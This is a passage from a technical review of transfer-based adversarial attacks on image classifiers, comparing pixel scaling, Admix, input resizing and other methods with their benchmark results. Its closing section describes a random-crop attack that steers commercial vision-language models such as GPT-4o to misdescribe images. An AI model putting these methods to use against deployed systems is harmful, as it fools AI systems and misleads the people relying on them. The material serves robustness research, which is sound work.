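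They chose L and H based on attack success against the same five networks used in the final comparison. This may have inflated the results for Inception v3. However, the complete attack, which also mixes in other images, beat SIM in every transfer test with five other surrogates too.

Attacks can vary the colour towards which an image fades, as well as how far it fades. SIM's copies all lie on a straight line between the image and the point where every input value is zero. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* adds lines towards other plain colours. Each of the red, green and blue channels can end at −1, 0 or 1, which gives 27 colours, including black, white and the middle grey at zero. The researchers ranked these by how well the resulting attacks transferred on a separate set of 1,000 images, then used the best eight with four copies each, or 32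 gradients per step. Replacing SIM's grey with the best single colour improved transfer by more than 1 point on average, with no extra computation.

They also trained a five-layer network to estimate how far an image can fade along each path before the classifier changes its answer. The network outputs a ratio r between 0 and 1, and each copy keeps a share 1 − r(1 − 1/2^i) of the original. With r = 0.8, the fifth copy (i = 4) keeps 25% of the image instead of 6.25%. This limit added about 1 point to plain SIM and up to 5 points to the version with several colours. The limit seems to matter more when some paths lead to colours that the surrogate tolerates less well.

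### Mixing in other images

Wang, He and colleagues extended SIM by adding a faint second picture to the image before scaling it. Their attack, Admix, chooses m₂ images x′ from other classes at random in each step and computes the gradient at

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{1}{2^i}\,(x^{adv}_t + \eta \cdot x')$$

for every combination of x′ and i. With m₂ = 3 and five scales, it needs 15 gradients per step, or 150 per image over ten steps. Setting the strength η to 0 turns Admix back into SIM. The second picture affects only the gradient calculation and never becomes part of the adversarial example, so it uses up none of the budget.

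Admix is based on mixup, a training method that blends two images and their labels. Using mixup directly in an attack on Inception v3 lowered white-box success from 100% to 71.8% and barely improved transfer. Mixup treats both images equally, and its mixed label brings in the gradient of an irrelevant class. Admix keeps the second image faint and the original label unchanged. When Wang, He and colleagues tested the two changes separately, keeping the label improved mixup and keeping the second image faint improved it more. Combining them worked best.

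Transfer was best at η = 0.2 or slightly above. Using more than three added images improved results against adversarially trained networks but tended to worsen them against ordinary ones.

Wang, He and colleagues suggest that faintly overlaying an image from another class moves the input closer to the decision boundary, where the gradient gives a better direction. They tested this by replacing the overlay with CutMix, which pastes in a rectangular patch from another image and need not bring the input closer to the boundary. CutMix transferred much less well than Admix, and less well than SIM against adversarially trained networks. This shows that information from another class is not enough to improve transfer. But a pasted patch also hides part of the object, so the result is only weak evidence for the boundary explanation. Measuring how far each mixed image lies from the boundary would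 test that explanation more directly.

Wang, Ying and colleagues criticise Admix for adding the second image without regard to the first. Suppose a pixel value is 0.1 in the original and 0.9 in the added image. With η = 0.2, the mixed value before scaling is 0.28, and almost two thirds of it comes from the wrong picture. Since pixel values are never negative on this scale, Admix can also only brighten a pixel. Their alternative, the mix mask, multiplies each value of the original by

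$$(1 - r) + 2r \cdot x'$$

With r = 0.5, the multiplier lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The pixel of 0.1 becomes 0.14 when the other image is bright (0.9) and 0.07 when it is dark (0.2). The mask therefore scales each pixel value by its own factor. To isolate the mask's effect, Wang, Ying and colleagues kept SIM's five scales and Admix's three added images, so both attacks used 15 gradients per step. The mask did much better than Admix against all five networks. Their full attack, US-MM, combines the mask with uniform scales.

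### How different the copies should be

Scaling an image by one constant leaves the ratios between its pixels unchanged. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability*, propose that copies improve transfer more when they differ more from the original, as long as the object stays recognisable. They measured the difference with LPIPS, which compares two images by their features inside a neural network and is higher for less similar images. The table gives LPIPS alongside the share of adversarial examples computed on ResNet-18 that fooled Inception v3.

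| Attack | LPIPS | Success against Inception v3 (%) | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation-Invariant Method | 0.25 | 57.4 | 1 |
| SIM | 0.48 | 79.3 | 5 |
| Admix | 0.73 | 83.6 | 15 |

The order agrees with their hypothesis, and we would expect the opposite order if the gain came from closeness to the original. However, the number of gradients rises with the difference between images. Averaging more gradients could by itself cancel some features peculiar to the surrogate, so these figures cannot separate the two effects.

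Wang, Zhang and Zhang's own attack follows from the hypothesis. It cuts the image into a 3 × 3 grid and applies a separate random transformation, such as scaling or a half-turn, to each block, keeping the blocks in place. It averages the gradients from 20 such images per step, so it too uses more varied copies and more gradients than SIM.

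## How much pixel scaling improves transfer

Adding pixel-scaled copies of the image to a momentum attack raised its success rate against other networks by about 24 percentage points in the original tests and by about 14 in a 2026 benchmark. Newer attacks that alter the image in other ways transfer much better. Researchers disagree about why averaging over altered copies helps.

### The original measurements

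Lin and colleagues tested SIM on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255 and Inception v3 as the surrogate. The table gives success rates (%) against three other undefended convolutional networks. TIM and DIM are the Translation-Invariant and Diverse Input methods, and TI-DIM combines them.

| Attack | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 20.7 | 18.5 | 15.3 |
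| Nesterov momentum | 52.6 | 51.4 | 41.0 |
| Nesterov momentum + SIM | 76.0 | 73.3 | 67.6 |
| TIM | 47.8 | 42.8 | 39.5 |
| TIM + Nesterov + SIM | 77.2 | 75.8 | 66.5 |
| DIM | 67.7 | 62.9 | 54.0 |
| DIM + Nesterov + SIM | 84.7 | 81.7 | 75.4 |
| TI-DIM | 66.1 | 63.0 | 56.1 |
| TI-DIM + Nesterov + SIM | 85.5 | 80.9 | 75.7 |

Only the second and third rows together show the effect of SIM alone, because those two attacks differ only in the scaled copies. SIM added 23.4, 21.9 and 26.6 points. Both attacks fooled Inception v3 itself every time, so the whole gain is in transfer.

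The other pairs add SIM and Nesterov momentum together, so SIM alone doesn't account for their gains of 17 to 33 points. Nesterov momentum probably contributes only a small part. Its look-ahead hardly moves the image when the attack divides gradients by their ℓ₁ norm, and in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Nesterov momentum beat ordinary momentum by only about 3 points on average over seven undefended networks.

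Against Inception v4, adding SIM cut the failure rate of the Nesterov attack from 47.4% to 24.0%, and adding SIM with Nesterov cut that of DIM from 32.3% to 15.3%, so both fell by about half. The drop in percentage points is smaller for DIM, but DIM had fewer failures to remove, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that random resizing already supplies part of the same benefit.

### SIM among newer attacks

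Wang and colleagues compared 19 attacks that transform the image before computing the gradient. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The table shows some of these attacks alongside MI-FGSM, which most of them build on. The first three targets are convolutional networks, the other four are vision transformers, and the last column is the mean over all seven.

| Attack | VGG-16 | MobileNet v2 | Inception v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin | Mean |
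|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 34.3 |
| SIM | 70.2 | 64.4 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 36.9 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 48.5 |
| DIM | 71.0 | 66.2 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 39.7 | 49.5 | 45.3 | 50.9 |
| Admix | 79.9 | 77.7 | 67.7 | 32.5 | 49.3 | 62.5 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
| US-MM | 90.1 | 88.4 | 78.8 | 37.5 | 57.5 | 72.4 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| SIA | 94.3 | 92.7 | 83.1 | 50.0 | 76.7 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 81.0 |
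| OPS | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.3 | 96.5 |

The table includes the two extensions of SIM (Admix and US-MM), Wang, Zhang and Zhang's block-by-block attack (SIA), and OPS, a 2025 attack that combines sampled transformations with random perturbations. SIM ranks 15th of the 19 attacks by mean success on these seven networks.

SIM's improvement is also smaller here, removing between 12% (ViT) and 30% (Visformer) of the failures, compared with half in the original tests. The ResNet surrogate is probably not the reason, because SIM and Nesterov together also removed nearly half of TIM's failures when Lin and colleagues used ResNet-101 as the surrogate. However, the targets differ, and the trained weights may too. Wang and colleagues note that newer ResNet weights in PyTorch's torchvision library were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. Two tests on the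 same architecture can therefore give different rates.

Momentum Integrated Gradients, another attack in the benchmark, averages the gradient at points along a line from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. If the baseline is black, those points are pixel-scaled copies of the real image with evenly spaced scales. Wang and colleagues class it as a gradient-based attack rather than an image transformation, but its success rates are within 1.2 points of SIM's on all seven targets. This suggests that evenly spaced scales work about as well as SIM's repeatedly halved ones when an attack uses only scaling.

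Recent papers often leave SIM out of their main comparisons. *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) and *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) instead compare their attacks with SIA, OPS and other recent methods. Other papers still use SIM as an add-on. For example, *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* combines it with a new way of computing gradients and reports higher success than with SIM alone.

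People who design attacks run most of these comparisons. The 2026 benchmark's lead author also co-wrote Admix and SIA, although OPS, which ranked first, is by another group. Jin, Zhang and colleagues put ten methods on a common platform in *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024), but they have also published a transfer attack.

### Giving every attack the same number of gradients

Wang and colleagues fix the budget and the number of steps, but the number of gradients per step varies by attack. SIM computes five gradients per step and DIM computes one, yet DIM's mean success is 2.4 points higher. Pixel scaling is therefore a poor choice for an attacker with little computing time.

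Wang and colleagues also attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3 together, which takes four gradients per step, a similar amount of computation to SIM. This attack succeeded 54.4% of the time on average against the four transformers, compared with 38.3% for SIM on ResNet-50 alone. SIA on one network reached 74.2%, but it uses 20 transformed images per step.

Liu, Ye and colleagues controlled for computation by giving six attacks the same number of transformed images, or views, in each step, from 10 to 101. Each attack ran for ten steps on a ResNet-18 surrogate with a budget of 16/255. They count twelve targets, but one is the surrogate. Their own attack, FRO, stretches and shrinks strips of the image, then tilts the whole image in perspective. DeCoWA, one of the other attacks, warps the image elastically. Each cell below gives the success rate against ResNet-50, then against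 CaiT, a vision transformer.

| Views per step | SIA | DeCoWA | OPS | FRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.4 / 54.0 | 80.4 / 56.3 | 79.8 / 55.0 | 91.8 / 73.5 |
| 21 | 92.3 / 59.8 | 85.8 / 64.1 | 87.5 / 67.4 | 95.6 / 78.9 |
| 101 | 94.9 / 66.2 | 91.0 / 72.7 | 94.0 / 82.6 | 97.6 / 85.0 |

The number of views can change the ranking. Against CaiT, OPS is 1 point ahead of SIA at 10 views and 16 points ahead at 101. Some of OPS's lead in the benchmark could therefore come from computation. The transformation's design still matters, since FRO with 10 views does better against CaiT than SIA and DeCoWA do with 101.

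FRO's lead may be somewhat inflated, because Liu, Ye and colleagues chose its settings by measuring how often attacks made on the same surrogate succeeded against convolutional and transformer targets. The table above leaves out two other attacks they report, CWT and SID, because two of their tables give different figures for them at 21 views.

Attacks that use the same number of views can have very different running times. At 101 views, FRO took 1.85 seconds per image on one graphics card, SIA 2.11, OPS 9.50 and DeCoWA 24.0. Much of this difference comes from the software. The code for FRO and SIA processes the views in parallel, while the code for OPS and DeCoWA processes them largely one after another. The parallel code is faster but needs about three times as much memory.

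SIM isn't among the six attacks, and it would probably gain little from more copies. The other attacks can draw a new random transformation for every view, whereas each extra copy in SIM is a fainter version of the last. In the tests of the path-augmented method, SIM did almost exactly as well with 32 copies as with five.

### Views as substitutes for other models

Liu, Ye and colleagues give a more precise version of the idea that altered copies reduce overfitting by acting as extra surrogates. They split the surrogate into a front end h, its first few layers, and the remaining layers g. Transformation T_i then gives the composite model

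$$g\big(h(T_i(x))\big)$$

All these models share the same weights, so they can give different gradients only if the transformations make the front end respond differently. The differences help transfer only if they also matter for the target model.

This account may explain SIM's modest results, though Liu, Ye and colleagues don't apply it to SIM. Halving the pixel values halves the responses of the first convolution, apart from its bias, and leaves their pattern unchanged. The pattern changes only once biases, stored normalisation statistics and activation functions act on the responses. Resizing or warping the image, by contrast, moves edges and textures and changes how well they match each filter.

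To test their idea, Liu, Ye and colleagues passed 21 views of each of 1,000 images through the early layers of ResNet-18 and of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. For each network they measured how far apart the responses to each pair of views were, then compared the two sets of distances. FRO had the smallest gap between the networks, 0.055, and transferred best. Among the other attacks, a smaller gap did not always mean better transfer. SIA had a gap of 0.116, smaller than those of OPS (0.126) and DeCoWA (0.193), but transferred less well than either from ResNet-18 to ViT-B/16. With only six attacks, the experiment gives weak support to the theory.

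Another version of the argument is that more varied views improve transfer. Liang, Cao and Xiao tested this by swapping the transformation in their attack, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the transformer ConViT as the target. MI-FGSM with no transformation succeeded 13.7% of the time. Affine changes, which keep parallel lines parallel, reached 41.3%, and perspective changes, which allow more freedom, reached 49.3%. More variety helped only within limits, as elastic distortion, which allows far more freedom still, reached only 23.0%. Liang and colleagues suggest that unconstrained warping disrupts the gradient direction by destroying the geometry of the object.

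SIA, which uses many views of one network, transferred from ResNet-50 to the transformers about 20 points better than the attack on four separately trained networks. This complicates the overfitting account, because if views only stood in for other models, the four networks should have done better. The four networks are all convolutional, however, so a perturbation may still overfit to what convolutional networks have in common. SIA also used about five times as many gradients.

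### Flat maxima around the adversarial example

The other main explanation is that an adversarial example transfers better when the loss around it is flatter. Suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks in some direction, one of height 10 that falls by 100 per unit of distance and one of height 6 that falls by 10 per unit. If the target's loss has the same shape but is shifted by 0.08, an example at the first peak has a loss of only 2 on the target, while one at the second has a loss of 5.2.

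*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* distinguishes two ways of measuring this. For a neighbourhood B of radius ξ around the adversarial example, and with J as the loss that the attacker wants to raise, they are

$$\Psi_0 = \max_{x' \in B}\big(J(x^{adv}) - J(x')\big), \qquad \Psi_1 = \xi \cdot \max_{x' \in B}\lVert\nabla_x J(x')\rVert_2$$

Zeroth-order flatness, Ψ₀, is the largest drop in loss nearby, and first-order flatness, Ψ₁, depends on the steepest nearby slope. RAP, the attack that Gubri and colleagues combined with flat surrogates, aims to reduce Ψ₀ by raising the lowest loss in the neighbourhood. The attack PGN aims to reduce Ψ₁ by penalising large gradients. In the benchmark, PGN's success rate averaged 75.7% over the seven undefended targets, more than twice that of MI-FGSM.

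But PGN also averages gradients over random points near the image, which could improve transfer without any search for flatness. An ablation in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* partly separates the two effects. The table shows attack success with Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The plain version is MI-FGSM with the gradient averaged over 20 random neighbours, each within three times the budget of the image. PGN uses the same number of neighbours and radius.

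| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | PiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging over neighbours | 79.9 | 75.5 | 46.0 | 44.3 |
| RAP | 84.5 | 76.7 | 23.7 | 26.6 |
| PGN | 85.6 | 81.6 | 50.7 | 51.2 |
| Full new attack (AFA) | 90.1 | 88.6 | 55.4 | 58.7 |

PGN scores only 5 to 7 points higher than averaging alone and needs extra gradients to estimate how the slope changes. RAP explicitly optimizes for flatness but does far worse than plain averaging on the two transformers. At the settings listed, RAP runs 400 steps with a ten-gradient search inside most of them, or roughly 3,400 gradients per image, compared with 200 for plain averaging.

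The new attack, AFA, is meant to avoid what the paper calls deceptive flatness. An attack that looks only at slopes can settle on a small plateau surrounded by steep drops, which appears flat from inside but transfers poorly. AFA therefore combines the two measures. For every random neighbour it computes a gradient g₀ there and gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃ at three points close by, then follows

$$g_0 + g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + \lambda\big(\beta(g_1 - g_0) + (1-\beta)(g_3 - g_2)\big)$$

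The bracket is the flatness term. In the paper, β is 0.5 and λ is half the step size, or about 0.003. The four gradients therefore have weights between 0.998 and 1.002, and the flatness term contributes almost nothing. AFA in effect averages 80 gradients per step, against 20 for the plain version. Some of the extra points lie slightly downhill in the loss, so raising the loss there may itself flatten the peak. The ablation can't separate this effect from the benefit of using four times as many gradients.

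The paper also derives an upper limit on how badly an example can do on the target. The limit consists of the example's result on the surrogate, the flatness, and the largest disagreement between the two models' losses near the example. An attack on the surrogate cannot directly reduce that disagreement, which is likely to be large when the architectures differ. The result therefore supports flatness in principle but guarantees little about transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer.

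Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, object to existing methods on another ground. These methods flatten the loss at the lowest point in the neighbourhood, but the loss can still be uneven between that point and the adversarial example. The new attack takes a small step δ straight downhill and adds the average loss along the way to its objective:

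$$S(x^{adv}) = \int_0^1 J(x^{adv} + s\,\delta,\; y)\,ds$$

Tao and colleagues approximate the integral with five points on the line, so each random neighbour needs six gradients, one at the neighbour and five along its path. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the mean success rate over five undefended targets was 42.6% for MI-FGSM, 65.6% for PGN and 67.5% for the new attack. With ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the gain over PGN was about 1.2 points. Tao and colleagues call the uneven path the primary cause of low transferability, but a gain of 1 or 2 points is too small to support that. Their measure also averages the loss along the path, so it doesn't directly detect a sharp dip.

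The flatness explanation fits SIM less well than it fits these attacks. With a budget of 16/255, the random neighbours lie within 48 steps of the image on the 0–255 pixel scale. Halving a pixel value of 204 changes it by 102 steps, and SIM's faintest copy changes it by 191. The scaled copies are far outside the region in which these papers define flatness. SIM could still reach flatter maxima indirectly. Measuring Ψ₀ and Ψ₁ around its finished examples and around those of an ordinary momentum attack would test this.

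### Transformer targets and targeted attacks

SIM's success rates in the benchmark are lowest against transformers, falling to 24.5% against ViT. Its mean gain over MI-FGSM was still slightly larger on the four transformers (15 points) than on the three convolutional networks (13 points). Pixel scaling helps against both kinds of model, but MI-FGSM on a convolutional surrogate has a low success rate against transformers to begin with.

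Everything so far concerns untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong class in advance. Targeted attacks are harder to transfer because two networks can both misclassify an altered image but assign it to different classes. Lin and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, and Wang and colleagues report no targeted results for pixel scaling. The "SIM" in Wang and colleagues' section on targeted attacks is the Semantic Injection Module, which is unrelated to pixel scaling and trains a network to generate perturbations.

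Several of SIM's successors were tested in both the untargeted and targeted settings, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Of these, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, and L2T learns which transformations to combine at each step. The targeted attacks ran for 300 steps instead of ten. The figures are means over the same seven undefended networks.

| Attack | Untargeted, 10 steps (%) | Targeted, 300 steps (%) |
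|---|---|---|
| BSR | 84.5 | 27.0 |
| DeCoWA | 81.8 | 25.9 |
| OPS | 96.5 | 23.7 |
| L2T | 85.5 | 77.6 |

Three of the four lose more than two thirds of their success rate despite taking 30 times as many steps, and OPS falls from first place to last. L2T beats the transformation attacks designed for the targeted setting, the best of which averaged 54.0%. An attack's success at causing any misclassification is therefore a poor guide to its success at causing a chosen one.

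Averaging over real networks fails even more clearly. A basic targeted attack on several networks at once succeeded 99.7% of the time on ResNet-50 but at most 0.9% of the time on each of the four transformers, whereas the untargeted version succeeded on them 32% to 68% of the time. SIM's copies differ less than separately trained networks do, so SIM is unlikely to make targeted attacks transfer well unless it is combined with other transformations.

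## Resizing the image instead of scaling its pixels

Scaling pixel values changes how strongly a network's filters respond to an image, whereas resizing changes what each filter responds to. Attacks that resize the image can transfer far better than SIM, especially when they are targeted, but resizing tends to weaken attacks that use an adversarially trained surrogate.

### What each operation does to a filter

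A convolutional filter multiplies the pixel values in a small window by its weights and adds up the results. Halving the image's width puts different pixels into the window. The table shows the responses of a filter with weights −1, 2 and −1 as it slides along a row of pixels. Here, halving the width means averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels.

| Row of pixels | Original responses | Pixel values halved | Width halved |
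|---|---|---|---|
| Fine stripes: 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 2 and −2 | 1 and −1 | 0 |
| Broad stripes: 0, 0, 1, 1, … | 1 and −1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −2 |

A normalisation layer that computes its statistics for each image could undo the change in the third column but not the one in the last column, where the fine stripes have vanished and the filter responds twice as strongly to the broad ones.

Resizing is a linear operation, since each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones. If the matrix R holds these weights, the chain rule gives

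$$\nabla_x J(Rx, y) = R^{\top}\,(\nabla J)(Rx, y)$$

where the gradient on the right is with respect to the resized image. Pixel scaling is the special case in which R multiplies every pixel by the same constant. For a real resize, Rᵀ spreads each gradient value over the original pixels that contributed to it, which smooths the gradient.

### The Diverse Input Method

The Diverse Input Method (DIM) comes from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. For a network that takes 299 × 299 images, each step of the attack works as follows:

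1. With probability one half, use the current image as it is and go to step 4.
2. Otherwise, draw a side length between 299 and 329 at random and enlarge the image to that size.
3. Place the result at a random position in a 330 × 330 frame and fill the rest with zeros.
4. Compute the gradient with respect to the original pixels and update the image as usual.

A side length of 310 leaves 20 spare rows and 20 spare columns, so the image can sit in 21 × 21 = 441 positions. Across all sizes, there are 11,439 possible inputs, but none enlarges an object by more than about 10%. The attack uses one input per step, and momentum combines the gradients from different steps.

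Xie and colleagues tested DIM on 5,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 15/255. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, adding DIM to MI-FGSM raised the success rate from 36.6% to 63.9% against Inception v4 and from 27.5% to 47.9% against ResNet-152. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, the rate rose only from 8.9% to 14.3%. They also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing with padding transferred best.

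Raising the probability of resizing the image improves transfer but lowers success against the surrogates themselves. Transfer is highest at a probability of 1, when the attack never uses the gradient of the unaltered image. The uniform-scale version of SIM also did better without the unscaled image. Xie and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that networks trained on the same data have similar decision boundaries, so an adversarial example that still works after small transformations is more likely to fool another network.

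### Larger size changes in targeted attacks

*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the S4ST paper, tests much larger changes in size. The targeted attacks ran for 900 steps, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates in per cent. Every row uses momentum and the Translation-Invariant Method's smoothing.

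| Transformation | 7 convolutional networks | 7 transformers | All 14 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| SIM | 7.3 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 4.24 |
| DIM | 32.8 | 12.0 | 22.4 | 0.29 |
| Plain resizing | 68.6 | 40.8 | 54.7 | 0.31 |
| BSR (block shuffle and rotation) | 77.2 | 42.9 | 60.0 | 1.14 |
| S4ST | 89.2 | 70.3 | 79.8 | 0.41 |

Plain resizing computes one gradient per step and SIM computes five, so extra computation can't explain the 50-point difference. Plain resizing is also simpler than DIM because it leaves out the padding, yet it did better with the same range of sizes. Widening the range raised success further.

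S4ST adds three steps to this. It first applies a random change to the whole image, such as a flip, a rotation, noise or blur, and then cuts the image into six blocks. Finally, it shrinks or enlarges each block by a random factor of up to 1.9, padding the shrunken blocks and cropping the enlarged ones to keep their dimensions the same. On a test with ten target classes, S4ST succeeded 89.9% of the time against convolutional networks, compared with 80.7% for the best generative attack, which trains a separate network on 50,000 extra images. S4ST worked poorly against strongly defended targets. One adversarially trained network gave the chosen class for only 1.3% of the images, although it misclassified 30.6% of the images it had originally classified correctly.

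Peng and colleagues' explanation for the success of resizing contradicts the loss-preserving idea behind SIM. When they resize a photograph of a vase, ResNet-50's confidence in different classes changes greatly. They argue that each size brings out content that the network otherwise overlooks, so a perturbation that turns all of this content towards the target class must be more general, much as if the attacker had trained it on many images.

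To test this, they resized each attack's finished examples and measured how far the surrogate's original top 50 classes fell in its ranking. Attacks that lowered the ranking further also transferred better, even those that do no resizing. They acknowledge that the comparison covers only a handful of published methods. A perturbation that is strong for any reason would also probably score well on both measures.

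### Blurred copies and moved copies

Two attacks from 2025 use copies described as multi-scale, but they change the image in quite different ways. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (Guo, Wan et al., 2025) presents the Segmented Gaussian Pyramid, which blurs the image and makes three copies by dropping every second row, every second column, or both. It then repeats these steps on the smallest copy, which gives six copies besides the original. Before computing gradients, it stretches all the copies back to the original dimensions. This returns objects to their original size with only fine detail lost, so the attack varies sharpness more than scale.

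With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the average success rate over seven defences was 13.0% for DIM, 22.9% for SIM, 28.5% for Admix and 32.8% for the pyramid. The pyramid computes seven gradients per step, compared with 15 for Admix. Guo and colleagues also report that combining the pyramid with DIM raised the average to 46.0%, which is 33 points above DIM alone and about 13 points above the pyramid alone.

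The Spatial Invariance Diversity attack (SID), described in *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), relies on classifiers usually recognising an object wherever it lies in the picture. At each step, it makes 20 copies of the image, shrinks them by 0.5% to 10%, and puts each at a random position in a frame of the original size. It also flips some copies and divides each copy into four blocks. It blends a miniature of the whole image into about half the blocks, so one copy contains the object in several places.

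| Attack, Inception v3 surrogate | ResNet-152 | ViT-B | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM (1 copy) | 59.7 | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| SIA (20 copies) | 88.9 | 46.4 | 61.6 |
| BSR (20 copies) | 87.1 | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| SID (20 copies) | 92.0 | 58.1 | 77.3 |

DIM is at a disadvantage here because it computes only one gradient per step. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ran a comparison in which DIM used as many copies as SID and SID did no blending. SID's shrinking and moving still transferred better. Blending helped more against ordinary networks, while shrinking and moving helped more against adversarially trained ones. The success rates can't be compared directly with those of Guo and colleagues, whose DIM attack succeeded 18.5% of the time against an adversarially trained Inception v3 at the same budget.

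### When resizing weakens the attack

The surrogates in these tests were trained normally. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) ran the same attack on different surrogates. They used MI-FGSM with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps on 1,000 ImageNet images, and varied the probability of a random resize and pad from 0 to 1. Their version of DIM shrinks the image to 90% of its side length, whereas the original enlarges it. As the probability rose, adversarial examples made on a normally trained ResNet-50 transferred better, while those made on adversarially trained networks transferred worse.

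| Target | Ordinary ResNet-50: without → with DIM | Adversarially trained ResNet-50: without → with DIM |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 51.9 → 66.5 | 86.0 → 80.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9 → 49.2 | 82.3 → 75.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 → 54.1 | 68.6 → 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 → 64.6 | 66.9 → 50.7 |
| Mean | 44.0 → 58.6 | 76.0 → 65.7 |

The adversarially trained surrogate was still the better one with DIM on. The main problem with DIM is therefore that an evaluator who uses this surrogate and leaves DIM on by default loses about 10 points of attack success, which makes the defence under test look safer than it is.

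A small amount of adversarial training reverses the effect. Jiang and Chen attacked Swin-B using each of a series of ResNet-50 networks that differ only in the perturbation budget of their adversarial training.

| Training budget (in 1/255) | Without DIM | With DIM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 |
| 0.5 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 |
| 1 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 |
| 2 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 |
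| 4 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 |
| 8 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 |

Against ViT-B the turning point was less clear, and the loss was unmistakable only from a training budget of 2/255.

The size of the effect depends on the images, the target and the attack:

- On CIFAR-10, with a resize probability of one half, DIM added 2 to 4 points for ordinary surrogates and cost two robust ones about 4. At a probability of 1, the gain for an ordinary ResNet-18 had practically disappeared.
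- On CIFAR-100, DIM changed success by at most 1.5 points for any surrogate.
- Robust targets can hide the loss. On CIFAR-10, DIM cost one robust surrogate 6.8 points against VGG-16 but nothing against an adversarially trained target.
- Adding DIM to ten published attacks weakened all ten on the robust surrogate and strengthened nine on the ordinary one. Many of these differences were too small to distinguish from noise, and the attacks resemble one another, so they don't count as ten separate confirmations.

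All the robust surrogates had adversarial training under an ℓ∞ budget, so the results may not hold for other kinds of robust network.

To explain the reversal, Jiang and Chen treat the surrogate's gradient as a useful signal plus noise. Averaging over resized images removes noise but also turns the signal in a slightly wrong direction. Let ρ be the ratio of signal to noise, c the cosine of the angle by which resizing turns the signal, and v the factor by which resizing and averaging change the noise-to-signal ratio. The squared alignment between the attack direction and the signal is then

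$$\text{without resizing: } \frac{\rho}{\rho+1}, \qquad \text{with resizing: } \frac{c^2\rho}{\rho+v}$$

The measured ρ was about 1 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 37 for the adversarially trained one. With made-up values of c = 0.9 and v = 0.2, resizing raises the alignment from 0.71 to 0.82 for the first network and lowers it from 0.99 to 0.90 for the second, which has almost no noise to remove.

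Measurements on 15 surrogates partly support this account. On all six ordinary surrogates, averaging the gradient over 20 random versions of DIM left less variance than a single ordinary gradient has, but on eight of the nine robust surrogates it left more. DIM shifted the gradient by a similar amount in both groups. The ninth robust surrogate, trained with a budget of 8/255, has a gradient as noisy as an ordinary network's, so resizing should help, yet DIM reduced transfer from it by 6.6 points. Real gradients also differ considerably from the linear model, and a threshold computed from a variant of that model gave correct predictions for only two of seven new surrogates.

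A simpler test worked better on ImageNet. Jiang and Chen measured how much a little noise changes the gradient's direction, much as Benz and colleagues did, and switched DIM off if the average cosine exceeded 0.92. With that threshold fixed in advance, the test correctly predicted whether DIM would help or hurt on all seven new surrogates. On CIFAR-100 it was right for only three of seven. Across all 27 cases they counted, it was no more accurate than predicting from whether the surrogate was adversarially trained.

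### Random crops against vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. To attack a commercial one, researchers usually use public image encoders such as CLIP as surrogates and change an image until its internal representation resembles that of a chosen target image. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, cut out a random part of the image at each step and enlarge it to full size. An attack succeeds if a language model judges the attacked model's descriptions of the altered image and the target image to be similar enough. On 100 images with a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

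Most attacks failed without the random crops, while cropping the target image made little difference. Rotating or shifting the image worked fairly well. Colour jitter, which changes brightness and colour and so is the most similar to pixel scaling, did much worse.

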